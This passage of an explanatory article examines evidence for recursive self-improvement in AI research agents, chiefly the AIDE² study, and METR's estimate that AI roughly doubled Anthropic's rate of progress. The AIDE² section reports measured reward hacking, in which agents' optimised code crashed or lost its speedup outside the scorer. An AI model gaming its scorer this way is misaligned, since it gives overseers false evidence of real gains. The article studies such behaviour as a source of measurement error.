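The order matters because the changes interact. Made one at a time from the original settings, they add 3, 5 and 11 points, or 19 in total. The other 3 points appear only when the changes are combined. Under the old rule, for example, the larger budget adds 11 points to the old agent's score and 12 to the new agent's. The Shapley value divides each such extra point equally among the changes that produced it. This equal split is a reasonable convention, but the data give no evidence for it.

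The range of 3 to 5 points is more informative than the average of 3.8. A different agent could lose 3 points at the low budget and gain 10.6 at the high one, under either rule. Its Shapley value would also be 3.8, but someone with $6 per task should keep the old agent, and someone with $18 should switch. The range of −3 to 10.6 shows this. A single figure is useful mainly for comparing the three causes, and in the company's case the budget contributes most in every order.

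### AIDE²: hidden scores and fixed budgets

Few published studies combine even some of these controls. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* examines 90 studies that call their own systems recursively self-improving. It found that 60% test on tasks not used for any selection, 37% compare at a matched budget, and 22% repeat the whole search and test the results independently. The 60% figure is probably too high, because a sample checked by people gave 45%.

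Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built several of the controls into AIDE², a system that improves a research agent. The agent receives a program and a measurable goal, such as making a trained model more accurate. It edits the program repeatedly, guided by a public score, until it has spent a fixed number of dollars on tokens and experiments. It then submits one solution, which the evaluators score on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over a fixed set of tasks.

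An outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best on the public score, so the hidden evaluation changed which rewrites the system kept.

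The seven accepted rewrites are weaker evidence than they seem. If all versions are equally good and their scores differ only by independent luck, the second version has a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. As *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* points out, 99 useless rewrites would then set

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 = 4.2

records on average. The standard deviation is about 1.9, so seven would not be very surprising. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

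The scoring rule also changed slightly. One task's scoring script crashed on every test case if any one case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a sensible repair, but it could account for part of the rise to 0.778. Srikanth and colleagues could measure its effect by grading the starting agent with the same patch.

The best evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the search. ALE-Bench has optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench has machine-learning contests, FML-Bench has research projects, and WeatherBench 2 asks the agent to improve a weather-forecasting model. Each score comes with its standard error, and higher is better:

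| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Final agent | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's own agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent by more than 2.5 standard errors on every benchmark. Luck in the search can't explain that, and the patched script was not involved. The final agent was clearly better than Weco's own agent on ALE-Bench and about level with it on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. Its lead on WeatherBench 2 is large but is based on three runs of a single task. A version from step 47 did about as well as the final agent on everything except ALE-Bench, so the second half of the search added little on the other benchmarks.

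Extra compute is also an unlikely explanation. Both agents had $5 per run on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench and $15 on WeatherBench 2. On FML-Bench, both were limited to 100 steps, which matches their compute less closely. With $20 per run and a longer time limit, the final agent's ALE-Bench score rose only from 1,790 to 1,858. With the same $20, the starting scaffold scored 1,796 even when it used Claude Fable 5, a much more expensive model than the final agent's Gemini 3 Flash.

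That last comparison is not entirely fair, because 48 of the starting scaffold's runs at the larger budget ended early. The starting scaffold puts the full history of its attempts into each prompt, which eventually becomes too long for the model's context. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which made its prompts up to about 50 times smaller. A crossed experiment would therefore show the scaffold and the budget interacting, partly because the starting scaffold can't use all of a large budget.

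Srikanth and colleagues also checked for gains that exist only in the score. In 38 cases, they put the agents' faster graphics-chip code into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the code crashed there or kept less than half the speedup it had shown in isolation. Such cases fell from 21 (55%) for the starting agent to 12 (32%) for the final one. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that the search made the agent more likely to exploit its scorer.

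### Does the "self" do any work?

In AIDE²'s main run, Weco's own agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, made all the rewrites. The improved research agents never did the rewriting themselves, so the main results show that an automated search can improve an agent, but not that a better agent improves itself faster.

To test the stronger claim, researchers can have the old and the new agent each try to improve a copy of the same agent, with the same budget. The researchers then compare the two resulting agents on held-out tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calls this a swap test.

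More data from an ordinary run can't replace the swap, because in such a run the improver and the agent it works on change together. Suppose agents A and B both score zero, but any improver can raise A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later improver seems far better, although the two are equally good. Gains can also shrink while the improver gets better, because the agent has less room to improve.

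Srikanth and colleagues started from the version at step 47 and swapped which agent rewrote it. In three runs, that version rewrote copies of itself for 50 steps. In another three, Weco's agent did the rewriting. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The step-47 version reached its final level after roughly 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's agent, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. The experiment also didn't test the starting agent as a rewriter, so it can't show whether the search made the agent better at improving agents than it was at first.

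*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a clearer result. It compares an original improver with a rewritten one, using the same released starting system, equal budgets and hidden test data. The rewritten improver added 7.2 points on average, and the original added 4.9. This is the right comparison, but it covers only one starting system at one budget, and the 2.3-point advantage could easily differ with another system or budget.

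The evidence for better improvers is positive but limited. According to *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, 26 of the 90 studies claim a better improver, but only 4 of those 26 run the swap at a matched budget. Three of the four found the later improver better. The fourth tested STOP, a program that rewrites its own improvement procedure, and found that the rewritten improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

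Many studies instead run the whole search twice, once with an improver that changes and once with a fixed one, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the improver fixed lowered the average SWE-bench Verified score by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. This suggests that letting the improver change helps. But the two searches produce different agents along the way, so the improvers work from different starting points.

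*Hyperagents* moves agents from earlier runs into a new domain, mathematics grading, and lets them continue improving. They progressed faster than a fresh agent, but the final difference was not statistically significant. The experiment transferred both the improver and the agent that does the tasks, so either could have caused the faster progress.

Improvers given equal budgets may not use them equally. *RSI-Env* (2026) gives a model 30 hours to improve itself, and gives two stronger models, Astra and Sol, the same time to improve it. In two of the test conditions, the model working on itself used 25 to 29 hours, while Astra used 4 to 7 and Sol used little more than one. The stronger models were not consistently better improvers, but this may be because they stopped too soon. Researchers who run a swap should report how much of the budget each improver used, as well as the budget itself.

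### How many tasks a five-point difference needs

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference Δ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − Δ²)/Δ²,

where q is again the share of tasks on which their results differ. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If Δ is 0.05 and q is 0.20, then

n = 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/0.0025 ≈ 620.

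If the agents differed on only 10% of tasks, about 310 tasks would be enough. If each agent ran on its own set of tasks, each set would need almost 1,600. Detecting a 3-point difference with q at 0.20 takes about 1,740 shared tasks, more than three times the size of SWE-bench Verified.

A study with only 60 tasks has about a 14% chance of detecting a true 5-point gain. The measured gain would have to be at least 11 points to be statistically significant, so the few studies that detected the gain would report more than twice its real size.

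In the company's case, 620 tasks would give 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 6.5 points for the 3-point difference and 1.5 to 8.5 points for the 5-point one. The outside group could be fairly confident that the new agent is better under the new settings, but not under the old ones. Showing that the gain really differs between the two settings would take nearly 8,000 tasks if the errors in the two comparisons were independent.

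Running both agents on 620 tasks at both $6 and $18 per task would cost about $30,000, which is more than the whole Darwin Gödel Machine search cost. A developer can spend less by running the eight-score experiment only on the final agent and using cheaper tests for earlier versions.

Comparing search methods requires repeating the searches, not just adding tasks. Given the spread between runs in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, each method would need about 40 runs rather than 12 for an 80% chance of confirming the paper's 1.9-point lead over the Huxley-Gödel rule.

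Improvement is harder still to detect on research tasks because agents rarely succeed. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent five research problems taken from published papers. The agent beat the supplied baselines in 1 of 15 runs. Detecting a doubling of that success rate would take over 300 runs of each agent, and each run takes 12 to 24 hours and costs $10 to $20.

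### Missing models, leaking tests and untested budgets

If the old agent's model is no longer available, the outside group can rescore its saved outputs but can't run it at the higher budget, so the scores of 41% and 47% would be missing. In every order that the six remaining scores allow, the agent's share is exactly 3 points. This result looks precise only because the comparisons that would have given 4 and 5 points are missing.

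Running both scaffolds on a newer model would test the scaffolds, but the gain may differ from the original, as it did when the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents changed models. Developers can partly avoid this problem by saving several attempts per task while the old model is still available, so they can later measure what extra attempts would have achieved. An open model reduces the risk of losing access because anyone can keep a copy of its weights.

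Hidden tests also leak information when developers use them to choose between versions. AIDE² checked its private scores after every working rewrite, so its final results had to come from other benchmarks.

Evaluators can slow the leak by reporting only whether a new version is better. That answer has two possible values, compared with 501 for a score on 500 tasks. After ten such answers, a developer following a fixed plan can end up with one of at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 agents. If these were all equally good, luck would add at most about 3.2 standard errors to the chosen agent's score on average. The actual leak may be much smaller. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites studies of image recognition and data-science contests that found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

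Two budgets may also be too few, because the order of two agents can change between or beyond them. *TIDE* (2026) tracks how many tasks models have solved after each turn. In the navigation game FrozenLake, GLM-4-32B had solved no more tasks than a small Qwen model in the early turns, but it eventually solved 67% to Qwen's 59%. This comparison is between models, but a scaffold that spends its first steps planning could easily show the same pattern. The company's results at $6 and $18 therefore don't show which agent would be better at $2 or $50.

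### Which control tests which explanation

In practice, a result refutes an explanation only if its interval is narrow enough to exclude an effect that matters.

| Explanation | Control that tests it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent improved | Old and new agents with the same rule, tasks and budget | No gain at any setting |
| The scoring rule changed | Both agents scored under both rules | The full gain remains under the old rule |
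| The tasks changed or the result is luck | The same held-out tasks for both agents, with repeated searches | The full gain recurs on held-out tasks in repeated searches |
| Extra compute did the work | The old agent with the new budget and a simple loop to use it | The new agent keeps its full lead at equal cost |
| Self-training only made the model more reliable | Many attempts per problem, with a frozen control | The trained model solves problems that the original can't solve within a stated number of attempts |
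| The agent became a better improver | Old and new improvers working on identical agents with equal budgets | The new improver's products are no better |

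## Is AI or compute speeding up progress at Anthropic?

Researchers can't run the same laboratory both with and without AI assistance, so to judge whether a laboratory is speeding itself up, they have to compare its progress over time and work out what changed. The best-documented case is Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff use AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speedup to AI, because he thinks Anthropic also used much more compute for experiments.

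### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It relies on an idea from school testing: examiners can compare pupils who sat different exams if they know how hard the questions were. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index on the same scale:

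p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A fitting procedure finds the values that best match all the recorded answers. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On a question with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 answers correctly 27% of the time, compared with 50% at 140, 88% at 160 and 95% at 170. Moving from 130 to 140 therefore adds 23 percentage points and moving from 160 to 170 adds only 7, although both gains are ten points on the index.

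Anthropic's version, AECI, also covers models the company has not released. To measure acceleration, METR divides the slope of this index since October 2025 by its slope before then. If the index rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would grow about 14-fold each year at 19 points a year, compared with fourfold at 10 points.

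As with time horizons, equal steps on the index may not be equal improvements, so the ratio depends partly on the scale.

A single jump can also look like a lasting change of speed. Suppose the index rises by 10 points a year but jumps by an extra 6 points halfway through the final year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced measurements from that year has a slope of about 19 points a year, so the ratio is again 1.9 even though the underlying rate never changed. Checking whether progress stayed faster requires scores from models released after the jump.

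The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in speed, could explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They are useful evidence against a single jump, but they cover only four months.

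### What METR could see and what it found

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The METR summary that Mowshowitz quotes lists data on internal benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic improvements, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

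In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

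The main estimates are:

| Basis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Every figure is above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but its size is far less certain. The 95% interval reflects only the scatter of the scores under one method, and a different method (second row) can reduce the acceleration to almost nothing.

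METR offers two explanations for the 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The first explanation would support a figure nearer 1.4, while the second would be more compatible with 1.9. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, since a follower can copy methods that already work.

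METR's comparison starts from March 2024, and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's caveat that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. An Epoch AI analysis gives this caveat some independent support. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Progress on three of the measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others.

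If Anthropic's index rose at 6 points a year for the first 7 months of the comparison period and at 12 points a year for the remaining 12 months, the average would be 9.8 points a year. A later rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times this average, but only 1.6 times the 12 points a year that Anthropic had already reached.

The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is concerned messier work may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration in 2024. WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and companies have probably not trained their models for such conditions. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for this measure, so it could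 have missed a change.

Data from real work also make it harder to read the index as a measure of research ability. Naam puts the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, far below what the index would predict. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and the low levels at Google and OpenAI don't rule out a doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress.

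Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. This measure needs no benchmark tasks, but base models have not yet had the training that teaches them to reason and act, so their perplexity does not reflect progress in that training.

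### Why METR rules out training compute

Training compute is the computation a company uses to produce a model. METR, which could check Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute may still have kept growing. But if it grew equally fast before and after October 2025, it added about the same amount to the index each year in both periods, so it can't explain why the index started rising faster.

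The rest of the slope must then have risen by more than the total. Ajeya Cotra goes through this reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but was not part of this project and has not seen the redacted evidence. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are methods that get more out of the same compute.

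On a logarithmic scale, the contributions of training compute and better methods add up. Suppose each used to contribute 5 of the 10 points gained each year. If the total doubles to 20 and training compute still contributes 5, better methods contribute 15, three times as much as before. If training compute used to contribute only a third of the total, better methods have to contribute 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra's own range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up is uncertain.

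So better methods arrived much faster. AI could have made Anthropic's researchers more productive, they could have run more experiments, or both. Experiments use research compute, which is separate from the compute used to produce the final model, so ruling out one kind of compute as the cause doesn't rule out the other.

### METR's case for giving AI most of the credit

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this judgement is substantially uncertain. Cotra says METR's detailed reasons are among the redactions.

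If the causes multiply, as they do in most models of research, 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up is a factor of 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67. The other causes together account for the remaining factor of 1.14. METR believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. People still direct the work, and AI mainly assists them.

Some of the public evidence for AI's role comes from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double their rating a few months earlier with an older model, Mythos 5. METR calls the surveys and interviews hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) had given little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and previous evidence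 that people judge such things badly. The newer polls probably share at least some of these faults.

The meaning of "12 times as productive" also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition, under which a fourfold speed-up means that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee, without any AI, do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood considered even a fourfold speed-up in this sense very unlikely at the time. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast but spends most of the day on other things is much less than 12 times as productive.

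Cotra nevertheless finds the 12 surprisingly consistent with METR's estimate. She assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each. If research compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise 4- to 9-fold to make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast. She raises this to perhaps tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This calculation depends on research compute staying on trend, which Tadepalli disputes.

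### The missing compute for experiments

Tadepalli argues that because AI has made Anthropic's researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute. He argues that METR's 80% includes the effect of both the productivity gain and the added compute.

He uses Greenblatt's model, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour includes work by people and by AI. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling research compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. Doubling both doubles progress (1.46 × 1.37 ≈ 2).

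The next step is to ask how much research compute a sensible company would buy. In this model, the progress gained from one more unit of compute is proportional to

(labour / research compute)^0.55.

If AI doubles the labour, each extra unit of compute becomes 46% more useful. If the price of compute stays the same, the company should keep buying until an extra unit is only as useful as it was before, which happens when research compute has also doubled. In general, if AI multiplies labour by K, the company should multiply its research compute by K.

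The last step divides the credit. When both inputs rise by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale and compute supplies 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%:

- AI: 0.80 × 0.55 = 44%
- research compute: 0.80 × 0.45 = 36%
- other causes: the remaining 20%

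Some of METR's interviews are consistent with this. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back progress in the next 12 months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can add more compute.

Anthropic's revenue growth is indirect evidence that it could afford more compute. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in inputs such as spending probably accounts for much of the acceleration, though they don't settle how much AI contributed.

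### How well the objection holds up

Tadepalli's argument requires research compute to have grown faster than its earlier trend. This is its weak point, because Tadepalli infers that growth from Anthropic's incentives. A single internal chart could confirm or refute it. METR may have seen such a chart and already allowed for it in the 80%, but outsiders can't tell because METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

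Two numbers determine the result in Tadepalli's model: the weight of labour, and how much extra research compute Anthropic bought. Suppose AI made its researchers four times as productive. AI's share of the whole acceleration would then be:

| Weight of labour | Research compute 4 times its old trend | Twice its old trend | On its old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 32% | 46% | 80% |
| 0.55 | 44% | 57% | 80% |
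| 0.75 | 60% | 69% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 72% | 76% | 80% |

With Tadepalli's weight of 0.55, AI's share is below half only if research compute reached about 2.8 times its old trend. That is possible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but it would be a large shift in one year.

The weight of labour is also uncertain. In this kind of model, a company that spends its money well divides it between the inputs in proportion to their weights. Barlark reports that Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute, which would suggest a weight for labour below 0.5 and make AI's share even smaller. But spending on staff is a poor guide to that weight when AI agents do part of the work, because the agents also run on chips and their cost may be recorded as compute.

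Another reply is that compute gets more expensive as a company needs more of it. Chips are scarce, and Anthropic also needs them for training and for serving customers. Tadepalli accepts that each extra unit probably costs more than the last. But in his model, that cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute for AI's share to reach 80%. At that rate, Anthropic would buy only about 50% more research compute if AI made its researchers four times as productive.

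Even this would not fully restore METR's figure. Under the formula, AI accounts for 80% of the combined contribution of AI and research compute. If unrelated causes still account for 20% of the acceleration, AI's share of the total acceleration is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%.

Perhaps Anthropic couldn't reallocate its chips that quickly. Tadepalli replies that frontier companies constantly think about how to allocate compute, and that AI would reach 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. This is a fair point about priorities, but contracts and data centres can take longer than a year to arrange.

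The staff surveys create a problem for his argument too. In his model, if researchers were 12 times as productive and research compute had also grown 12-fold, software progress would have become 12 times as fast. Cotra calculates from METR's figures that it became about 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster depletion of easy ideas could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. So either the staff greatly overestimate their productivity, which seems likely, or research compute grew much less than labour, which would favour METR's side.

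Tadepalli makes a convincing case that research compute explains some of the speedup, and that ruling out training compute is not enough to rule out compute as a cause. His 44% estimate is much less certain because it depends on an assumed weight and an assumed purchase. A share from about a third to 80% seems compatible with the public evidence.

### Compute bought because of AI

METR and Tadepalli could agree on every quantity and still give AI different shares. If AI made experiments more useful and Anthropic therefore ran more of them, the extra progress has two causes. In the simplest version of the model, where both inputs double, the rate of software progress is:

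| | Research compute on its old trend | Twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers without AI | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| Researchers with AI | 1.46 | 2.00 |

This table gives results for each combination of AI and compute, which nobody can measure at a real laboratory. AI adds 0.46 if it is introduced before the compute and 0.63 if it is introduced after.

If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because of AI, its rate of progress would have stayed at 1.00 without AI, so AI is responsible for the entire rise to 2.00. This is the right way to assign credit when forecasting what happens as AI gets better, provided Anthropic can keep buying chips. If chips run short, further gains in productivity will speed up progress less.

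With AI but without the extra chips, the rate of progress would be 1.46. This is the relevant figure for someone considering a limit on research compute, which in this example would remove a little over half of the speed-up. Tadepalli argues that his result favours such limits. The 1.46 figure also applies to claims of self-improvement at equal compute, the standard used for the coding agents.

A company whose revenue grows tenfold a year would probably expand its experiments even if AI did nothing for its researchers, so some of the compute might have been added anyway. Progress from that part counts as compute's contribution under either way of counting.

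### The threshold in Anthropic's own policy

The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

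Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Both conditions are close calls. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't settle whether the rate has doubled, and the comparison should be with the fastest earlier period, which may have been faster than METR's average. The second condition is easily met at 80%, but at 44% it depends on whether compute bought because of AI counts as part of AI's contribution. The wording Cotra gives seems to treat compute as a separate cause.

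Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was accelerating research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development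 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How much of the work AI leads

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. People may mistake this for a measure of speed. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

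Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

The faster trend began around October 2025, when Claude led almost none of the work. AI-led work therefore can't explain the start of the acceleration, although AI working under closer human direction might explain part of it. This modestly supports METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

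The share of work that AI leads doesn't determine how much it speeds up progress. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly, the rest would take 74% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.35. The actual speed-up could be smaller because the amount of work isn't fixed. For example, if people complete 100 projects a month and AI adds 35 minor ones that people wouldn't otherwise have done, AI leads 26% of the 135 projects, but the original 100 take as long as before. The speed-up could also be larger than 1.35, because AI helps with work that people still lead.

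Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The evaluator is therefore again part of the system under test. A model might credit AI with work that a person directed, especially when the records contain the agent's detailed log but not the conversation in which someone chose the problem. If a newer model rated the later months, part of the rise could come from the change of rater.

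Anthropic could test this by having one unchanged model rate the records from both February and August, and by having people who don't know the dates rate a sample from each month. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company wants other developers to compile the same index and a third party to validate it. Rating errors alone probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. To connect that rise to faster progress, an outside reviewer would also need to know how much compute Anthropic used for research in the same months.
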